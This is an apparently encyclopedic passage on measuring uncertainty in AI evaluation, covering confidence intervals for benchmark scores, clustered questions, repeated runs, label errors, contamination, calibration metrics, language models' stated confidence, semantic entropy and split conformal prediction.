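The Wilson interval is centred as if the sample contained about two more right labels and two more wrong ones. It runs from 93.5 to 96.2 percent for 950 right out of 1,000, and from 84 to 100 percent for 20 out of 20. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases and found the Wald interval among the least accurate methods. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

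The right value of n depends on the question. If 50 of the 1,000 scans show a tumour, a classifier that never reports a tumour is right 950 times, so the hospital also needs to know the *recall*, the share of tumours that its classifier finds. For recall, n is only 50. If the classifier finds 44 of them, or 88 percent, the Wilson interval runs from 76 to 94 percent. To halve the interval's width, the staff need about four times as many cases, so getting a narrow interval for a rare condition can require a very large test.

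The random draw is usually the hardest part to achieve. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) warns that a large data set is not automatically representative. It cites the Apple Heart Study, which tested whether a watch could detect atrial fibrillation. The study had more than 400,000 participants, but their average age was 41, and the condition occurs almost exclusively in people over 65.

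Developers of language models mostly test on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. These questions aren't a random sample of the work a model will do in the future. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore assumes that they come from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. A confidence interval computed on that assumption describes average accuracy on similar questions. It doesn't cover changed conditions or show how wrong any single answer may be.

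### Related questions carry less evidence

The binomial formula also assumes the draws are independent, but benchmark questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage. A model that misinterprets the passage may get all ten wrong, so the tenth answer adds little information about accuracy beyond the first nine.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If each group has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, then

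design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of questions divided by the design effect. For 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the questions carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. A score of 95 percent then has a Wilson interval of roughly 91.7 to 97.0 percent, about twice as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent questions. Adding more questions to the same 100 groups would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.3, or about 333.

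The correlation between questions in the same group differs greatly between benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors with and without grouping, using results from Anthropic's models. Allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but added only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. Its effective sample size is only about 130, and allowing for the groups raises the margin of error at 75 percent accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

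Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants of each problem. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on each test. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, so their coverage fell from 99 percent to about 51 percent.

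Qiu corrected the intervals by multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect, using a ρ estimated from other questions. This brought coverage back to between 93 and 98 percent. An analyst who has only the test itself may be unable to make this correction. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, draws on 12 open-source projects. When Qiu took 40 tasks from a single project and resampled the results by project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one project provides no evidence of how much projects differ.

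### Repeated runs and new questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A score therefore varies for two reasons: the questions could have been different, and so could the answers. Miller writes the variance of an average score over n questions, with K runs of each, as

(variance between questions + average variance between runs / K) / n

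Running each question more times reduces only the second term, the variance between runs. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs is 1/6. Two runs per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

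How much this matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. A tester who wants the accuracy on these particular questions can ignore the variance between questions, because the questions are fixed. A tester who wants the accuracy on similar questions can't. For 1,000 questions under the same assumptions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per question | Accuracy on these 1,000 questions | Accuracy on similar questions |
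|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After running a 1,000-question benchmark 100 times, the tester knows the system's score on it almost exactly, but knows little more about how the system would do on other questions than after ten runs. Treating the 100,000 answers as independent would be a mistake, because they are clustered by question.

Miller advises against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are. This changes the model under test, and it can also increase the variation between questions, which extra runs can't reduce. If a model's chances of answering correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test, the variance between questions would be 1/12. At zero temperature, the model would always give its likelier answer, so it would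 get each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions would triple to 1/4.

### NIST's statistical models

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally distinguished between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy on all potential questions like them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. They tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and estimated both quantities in several ways.

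Their preferred method for generalized accuracy is a *generalized linear mixed model*, a kind of regression that other sciences have used for decades. In its simplest form, it gives each language model an ability a and each question a difficulty b, and relates them to the chance p of a right answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b

The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates the abilities and the curve's width from all the answers together, and then averages p over the curve. This average estimates accuracy on questions nobody has asked yet.

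NIST's *New Report* summarizes results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n. It gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts the variance between questions even though the questions are fixed. The intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed them and the regression narrowed them further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on the published questions might not hold on new ones.

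The regression can also show where the variation comes from. A set of language models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied less between runs but more between questions than results on the logic task. A tester should therefore spend more of the budget on new questions for the table task and more on repeated runs for the logic task.

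The regression's intervals are narrower partly because it relies on extra assumptions, including one about the shape of the difficulty curve. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions. But they can't use the regression to check whether the benchmark resembles the work a buyer needs done, since generalized accuracy refers only to questions like those already in the benchmark.

### Comparing two models

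Before a release, developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. If both answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in score on each question. Most models find the same questions hard, so much of the variation cancels. With r as the correlation between the two sets of scores,

SE(difference)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B

If two systems' scores each have a standard error of 0.7 points and the correlation between their scores on the same questions is 0.5, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 points without pairing. Even so, Miller estimates that under reasonable assumptions a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80 percent of the time.

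Grouping can matter less in such comparisons, because the difficulty of a group that is hard for both models also cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, whose questions fall into 14 subjects. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with an average of 859 questions per subject, even that correlation nearly doubles the variance. For two pairs, grouping multiplied the variance by 6.7 and 31.5, because one model's lead came mostly from particular subjects.

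### A few human labels and many machine labels

Expert checking is expensive, so developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. These grades are cheap but may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a few human grades to correct for the bias in many machine grades.

Suppose a machine has graded N answers, and both a human and the machine have graded a separate random sample of n answers from the same population. Let f be the machine's grade and Y the human's. The estimate of the mean is

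θ̂ = (average of f over the N answers) + (average of Y − f over the n answers)

The second average measures the machine's bias, and adding it removes that bias on average, however bad the machine is. The machine's quality affects only the precision. The variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose the machine passes 90 percent of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 500, it also passes 90 percent, but human graders pass only 85 percent. The machine has passed 35 wrong answers and failed 10 right ones. The correction is −5 points, so the estimate is 85 percent. Its margin of error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 points for the 500 human grades alone. The gain is modest because the machine disagreed with the humans on 9 percent of the answers. If they had disagreed on only 2 percent, with as many wrong passes as wrong failures, the margin would have been 1.4 points. Human graders alone would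 have needed about 1,800 grades to match that.

If the machine's grades are poor enough, Var(Y − f) exceeds Var(Y), and the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring them. A later version of the method multiplies f by a weight estimated from the data, so that useless grades have almost no effect on the estimate.

Grading an answer many times with the same model is a poor substitute for human grades. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from a range of models and prompts. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

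### Errors in the reference answers

V&V 20, the engineering standard for comparing simulation with measurement, assigns the measured value its own uncertainty, u_D. Human labels and benchmark answers also contain errors, but the binomial interval does not account for them.

Suppose a classifier with two possible labels is right on 95 percent of cases, and 3 percent of the reference labels are wrong at random. The classifier scores a point when it and the reference are both right or both wrong, so its expected score is

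0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923

With 1,000 cases and a score of 92.3 percent, the Wilson interval is 90.5 to 93.8 percent, which excludes the true accuracy. A larger test would make this worse because the interval would narrow around the wrong value. The score can also be too high. If the classifier learned from labels with the same mistakes as the test labels, it will reproduce those mistakes and the test will count them as correct.

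SWE-bench Verified scores a proposed software repair by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model could lose up to 16 percentage points on problems it had solved, which is far more than the sampling error on 500 tasks.

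The 59.4 percent can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models tended to fail, and those are the most likely to have tests that wrongly reject correct solutions. Problems that models pass are more likely to have tests that wrongly accept bad solutions, so developers who correct only the problems that models fail will tend to raise scores. An audit of a random sample would find both kinds of error and estimate the reference uncertainty, which could then be included in the interval.

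Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem, even though their answers are objective. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

Many tasks have no single right answer. Anglin notes that experts can reasonably disagree, and that researchers may then prefer to report agreement between human and machine without treating either as the truth. High agreement shows that a model could replace the human labeller, which is a weaker result than showing that the model is accurate.

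### Leaked questions and reused tests

Developers can't easily keep test questions out of a language model's training data, because they train it on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are published. If a model would get 70 percent of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76 percent. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training.

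One defence is to test models on data their developers can't access. NIST launched a programme to do this in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Another is to generate new variants of old questions, as GSM-Symbolic does. But differences between question templates account for about three quarters of the variance in Qiu's results, so a thousand variants of a few old questions are weak evidence about other kinds of question.

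A secret test set also loses value when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 95 percent, on 1,000 questions. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best score will average about 96.3 percent by luck alone. A developer who releases the best-scoring version and reports its score with the usual interval will overstate its accuracy. The engineers' holdout test avoids this problem by using data that played no part in choosing the version.

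In practice, reuse may do less damage than this example suggests, because versions of a model tend to make the same errors. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. If researchers had mainly been exploiting chance features of the old test, the top-ranked models should have lost their lead. Recht and his colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder and the models generalized poorly to them.

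### Validation by impression

Some researchers have no reference answers, or don't use them. In a *generative social simulation*, researchers assign personalities to many copies of a language model and let them interact, for example to study how a social network's ranking algorithm affects its users. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers on such simulations. In 15 of them, the researchers validated the simulation solely by subjective judgement, and in 22 this was the only primary validation technique. The judges included the researchers themselves, paid online workers and other language models. Some papers merely noted that the simulation resembled a familiar social pattern, such as an echo chamber.

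A judgement that behaviour looks believable has no error rate, so nobody can calculate an uncertainty interval for it. Most of the papers also relied on a single run. Because the models' responses are partly random, Larooij and Törnberg compare this to drawing conclusions from a single case study.

Researchers who used real data often measured the wrong quantity. Several compared the wording of simulated posts with that of real ones. For a study of ranking algorithms, when and how users react to each other matters more, and a simulation can get this wrong even if its wording is realistic. One group tested a reaction by checking whether an early like or dislike on a Reddit comment led others to follow. The simulated users followed the early vote more strongly than people do.

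## When can a model's own statements of uncertainty be believed?

A test score measures a model's average accuracy. If a classifier labels 95 percent of scans correctly, the score doesn't show which scans it got wrong. Many models also output a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, which a hospital could use to send doubtful scans to a radiologist. This only works if the stated uncertainty is accurate, and the hospital has to test that separately.

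### Probabilities from a single network

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z for each label. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2.2 gives the leading label 90 percent, and a gap of 4.6 gives it 99 percent.

Softmax probabilities can capture aleatoric uncertainty. If 30 percent of the scans with a certain appearance show a tumour, the network gets its best training score by outputting 30 percent for them. But softmax probabilities miss epistemic uncertainty. They add up to one for any input, including a photograph of a cat, and nothing makes them move closer together when the input is unlike the training data.

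Even on familiar data, a model's probabilities are often too high. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks can be accurate and still *overconfident*, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply. This happens partly because a network that already labels every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between its scores.

### Estimates from many models

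To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers compare the predictions of several models that all fit the data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use a standard formula to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a numerical prediction:

total variance = (average variance stated by the models) + (variance of their mean predictions)

The first term measures aleatoric uncertainty and the second measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four networks predict 98, 100, 101 and 105, and each outputs a standard deviation of 3 for the noise in the data. The first term is 3 squared, or 9, and the second is the variance of the four predictions, 6.5. The total is 15.5, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 3.9. More training data should shrink the second term but not the first.

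The simplest way to get several models is to train the same network from different seeds. The spread of predictions across this *ensemble* reflects optimisation error, but not faults that all the networks share. Haußmann and colleagues add that the networks may be too similar, making the spread too small. To counter this, a developer can train a *repulsive ensemble*, in which similarity between the networks is penalised.

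A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of weights and runs the network with each. Nobody can calculate the right distribution exactly for a large network, so developers usually pick the closest match from a family of simple distributions. The match tends to cover weights near one good solution and miss others that fit the data equally well.

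*Dropout sampling* takes less computation because it requires only one trained network. Developers often switch off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. If they also do this during prediction, the same input gives a different answer each time, and the spread of the answers is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate is rough because the spread also depends on how many parts the developers switch off.

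A *Gaussian process*, the tool that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for model error, needs no repeated runs. A formula called the *kernel* specifies how quickly the similarity between nearby values fades with distance. Suppose the function's variance is 1 before any measurement, and someone then measures it at one point with noise variance σ². At another point, whose value has correlation k with the value at the first, the remaining variance is

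1 − k² / (1 + σ²)

With σ² = 0.1, this variance is 0.09 at the measured point, 0.77 where the correlation is one half, and 1 far away. A Gaussian process therefore accounts for a lack of nearby data, which softmax does not. It also accounts for noise, although the usual version assumes the same amount everywhere. The measured value doesn't appear in the formula, so a surprising measurement will not widen the uncertainty band unless the modeller refits the kernel. If the kernel is wrong, the stated uncertainty will be wrong.

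Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, tested an ensemble of neural networks, dropout sampling and a Gaussian process on 1,000 artificial data points, with noise ten times as large in the middle of the range as at the ends. The ensemble's uncertainty bands closely followed the change in noise because each of its networks also output a standard deviation. Dropout sampling and the Gaussian process gave bands of nearly constant width.

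They then predicted neutron measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. The ensemble gave the narrowest bands and dropout sampling the widest, with the Bayesian network in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian network strikes a balance, but they don't report how often each method's bands contained the measurements, so readers can't tell which width was right.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

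A developer can test stated probabilities by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and counting how many in each group were right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90 percent confidence, and 800 are correct. Its accuracy is 10 points below its stated confidence. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of only about one point, so the model is overconfident.

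A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy of each group against its average confidence, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, all the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.10. If the model had stated 80 percent confidence in every answer, the ECE would have been zero, but the user still couldn't have told which answers to check. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

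*Scoring rules* also reward a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). Lower scores are better. Both rules are *proper*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q.

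The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. In the last row, 760 of the first 800 answers and 40 of the other 200 are correct.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 95% for 800 answers, 20% for the other 200 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.259 |

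Removing the overconfidence improves the Brier score by only 0.01, while separating the sound answers from the doubtful ones improves it by another 0.09. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove good calibration. A model can also get a good score by answering easy questions.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99 percent confidence adds 4.6 to the logarithmic total, and one given with 99.99 percent adds 9.2, while the Brier penalty for an answer never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score is the better choice if confident mistakes are dangerous, although a single one can dominate the total on a small test.

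Another weakness of the ECE is that errors within a group can cancel. Suppose half the answers in a group carry 82 percent confidence and are right 88 percent of the time, while the other half carry 88 percent confidence and are right 82 percent of the time. The group's gap is zero, even though its more confident answers are right less often. The ECE is also less stable than the Brier score. When Haußmann and colleagues repeated a small artificial classification test with ten random seeds, one network's ECE varied by about a third of its average and its Brier score by about a seventh.

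### Checking intervals for coverage and bias

For numerical predictions, the developer can measure coverage, which is the share of true values that fall inside the model's stated intervals. For 95 percent intervals, it should be about 95 percent. Haußmann and colleagues recommend combining this coverage test with a *bias test*, which checks whether the predictions are too high or too low on average, because a model can pass either test and fail the other.

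Suppose a model's temperature predictions have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree and are also 1 degree too high on average. An interval of ±2.65 degrees will contain the true value 95 percent of the time, so the model passes the coverage test. The interval implies a standard deviation of 1.35 degrees. A scientist who relies on that figure and averages 100 predictions would expect the average to be off by about 0.14 degrees, but it would still be about 1 degree too high.

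Physicists look for this with *pulls*, which are errors divided by the stated standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and the stated uncertainty is right, the pulls should average zero with a standard deviation of one. In the example, the pulls average 0.74. To find bias that comes from the training procedure, physicists also generate many artificial data sets from a known law, fit the model to each, and compare the results with the law.

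Coverage is also an average. If one case in six is hard, a model whose intervals contain the truth in 99 percent of easy cases and 75 percent of hard ones has 95 percent coverage overall. The user may need the intervals most in the hard cases. In an artificial test by Haußmann and colleagues, Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and repulsive ensembles all had nearly the right coverage within the range of the training data, but none was reliable outside it.

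### Temperature scaling

Developers can often reduce overconfidence without retraining the network. In *temperature scaling*, they divide every score by the same number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out data. A T above one moves the probabilities closer together. (A language model's temperature setting works the same way.)

Suppose a two-label classifier gives every prediction a probability of 90 percent but is right 80 percent of the time. To match its accuracy, the gap between the two labels' scores must shrink from 2.20 to 1.39, so T is about 1.58. The same T lowers a probability of 99 percent to 95 percent.

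Temperature scaling never changes which label ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. It can turn the first row of the table above into the second but not the third, because it adds no information about which predictions are wrong. A single T also can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about older patients and underconfident about younger ones. The developer needs access to the scores, which companies that sell language models often withhold. The fitted T is only reliable for data like the held-out data.

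### A comparison on measured data

When the heat flow into boiling water reaches a limit called the *critical heat flux*, the water suddenly stops cooling the surface well, which can damage the fuel in a reactor. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained models to predict this limit from measurements in heated tubes. They compared ensembles of 20 neural networks, Bayesian neural networks sampled 200 times for each prediction, and *deep Gaussian processes*, which stack Gaussian processes in layers. They built each kind both as a purely learned model and as a hybrid that corrects an older engineering formula, either Biasi's or Bowring's.

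Furlong and colleagues trained each model twice, once on 7,350 measurements and once on only nine, and tested it on about 900 others. If a model's predicted standard deviations are right, they should roughly equal its root-mean-square error.

| Model | Training points | Root-mean-square error | Average stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, purely learned | 7,350 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
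| Bayesian network, purely learned | 7,350 | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Ensemble, purely learned | 9 | 59% | 24% |
| Ensemble, correcting the Biasi formula | 9 | 8.8% | 1.9% |

With plenty of data, the ensemble was more accurate, but the Bayesian network's stated uncertainty was closer to its actual error. The ensemble's stated uncertainty was probably further off because each of its 20 networks outputs a single number, so their spread leaves out measurement noise. The comparison is rough, since a few large errors can dominate a root-mean-square figure, but Furlong and colleagues also compared the full distribution of errors with the stated uncertainties and again found the Bayesian networks better calibrated. The deep Gaussian processes did worse by most measures.

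With nine training points, the formula made the ensemble far more accurate, but the ensemble's error was more than four times its stated standard deviation. All 20 networks start from the same formula, so they tend to agree even where the formula is wrong. The purely learned ensemble also understated its error, but an engineer who saw its stated uncertainty of 24 percent would at least have reason not to rely on it.

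These figures come from favourable conditions. The database combines 59 experiments, and Furlong and colleagues shuffled the measurements before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test set probably contains many measurements closely related to those in the training data.

Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, used 22,872 measurements of critical heat flux. They set intervals meant to contain 95 percent of measurements by conformal prediction, which bases an interval's width on errors in held-out cases. The intervals contained 93.1 percent of the measurements in the test set. They contained 95.1 percent of all the measurements, but that figure is not a fair test because it includes the training data.

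### Token probabilities and post-training

A language model also uses softmax to assign probabilities to the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. The probability of a free-form answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which depends on the wording. If a model gives 45 percent to "Paris" and 45 percent to "It is Paris", each answer looks doubtful, even though the two make the same claim and total 90 percent.

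Developers first train a language model by minimising a logarithmic score. Because this score is proper, the training favours accurate probabilities for the next token. In *post-training*, developers then reward the model for answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and these rewards need not favour accurate probabilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions before post-training and much less so afterwards. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities.

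### Confidence in words

Users can also ask a language model how confident it is, without access to its probabilities. The model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

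A model's stated confidence is sometimes a better measure of its uncertainty than its token probabilities, and sometimes a worse one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that, after training on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, though still too high.

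A model may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in language models' internal activity that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal reduced the calibration error. A user can't make this adjustment without access to the model's internal activity.

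Larger models do better, but unevenly. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25 percent.

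Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, because it gave high confidence to many wrong answers. Within the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, which is not a meaningful difference from the best score with only 200 questions.

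ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, although the score also depends on accuracy. A more demanding baseline is a model's own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7 percent. Its actual 0.103 shows that its stated confidence carried real information about which answers were right. Claude Opus 4.6, which shared the best score, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Newer models have come out since this test.

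### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures how much they vary in meaning. A program groups answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one, and then calculates

−Σ p_c · ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean the same, it is zero.

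Semantic entropy detects errors well when they vary between sampled answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put trivia and science questions to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and collected 15 sampled answers per question in addition to each model's main answer. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 82 to 92 percent for wrong answers that changed between samples, but 36 to 54 percent for those that stayed the same in every sample.

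This failure follows from the method, because if a model gives the same right answer 16 times to one question and the same wrong answer 16 times to another, the entropy is zero in both cases, and no rule based only on agreement can tell them apart. Asking each question more times gives a better estimate of what the model will answer, but no evidence about whether the answer is true. The figure can even fall below 50 percent because some right answers vary between samples and so look more doubtful than the repeated errors.

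Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They compared models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the trend may differ for the largest commercial models. If it continues, checking whether answers agree will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

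Other signals from the same model did somewhat better on repeated errors. When Tan and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" as its confidence, the figure was 53 to 75 percent. It rose to between 75 and 86 percent when they trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to recognise errors from a model's internal activity.

Adding a probe on a second model raised the figure further, to between 81 and 93 percent, or 79 to 88 percent when the probes were trained on a different set of questions. The second model helped because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. The probes need answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. If both models learned the same misconception from their training text, they will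 agree on it, and finding the error will require outside evidence.

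## How does conformal prediction give guarantees without equations?

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a model's predictions into sets or intervals guaranteed to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time, even if the model's own uncertainty estimates are wrong. A developer first compares the model's predictions with the right answers in held-out cases to determine how large the sets must be to reach that rate. The program then returns a set of answers for each new case instead of a single one.

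*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and others in the late 1990s. Practitioners mostly use a 2002 version called *split conformal prediction*, because it takes far less computation than the original, which retrains the model for every possible answer.

### The algorithm

The developer trains the model and then leaves it unchanged. The remaining steps are:

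1. Collect n further cases with known answers. Statisticians call these the *calibration set*, although split conformal prediction doesn't adjust any probabilities.
2. Choose a *score* s(x, y), a number that gets larger the worse an answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x.
3. Calculate the score of the right answer in each of the n cases.
4. For an error target α, set the threshold q to the kth smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
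5. For each new input, return every answer whose score is no greater than q.

For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability the model gives to a label. With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10 percent, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because 90 percent of 100 (the 99 cases plus the new one) is 90. If that score is 0.8, each set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 20 percent. If the model gives a scan a 95 percent chance of showing a tumour, the set contains only "tumour". If it gives 60 percent, the set contains both "tumour" and "no tumour".

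For a numerical prediction, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error among 99 temperature forecasts is 2.1 degrees, every later interval is the forecast plus or minus 2.1 degrees. A developer who wants wider intervals for harder cases can divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve and the predicted standard deviations are half as large as they should be, the threshold will be about 3.3 instead of 1.64, which corrects for the overconfidence.

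### Why the coverage is guaranteed

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the standard proof from a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case's right answer, which is not yet known, make 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

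If the new score's rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so the new score can't exceed the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the right answer. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are smaller, so the new score exceeds the threshold and the set misses the right answer. The set therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of containing the right answer.

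If no scores are tied, the probability of coverage is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 99 cases, these limits are 90 and 91 percent, and the exact probability is 90 percent because 0.9 × 100 is a whole number. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the upper limit holds only without ties. For example, a model that gave every answer the same score would produce sets containing every answer, with 100 percent coverage.

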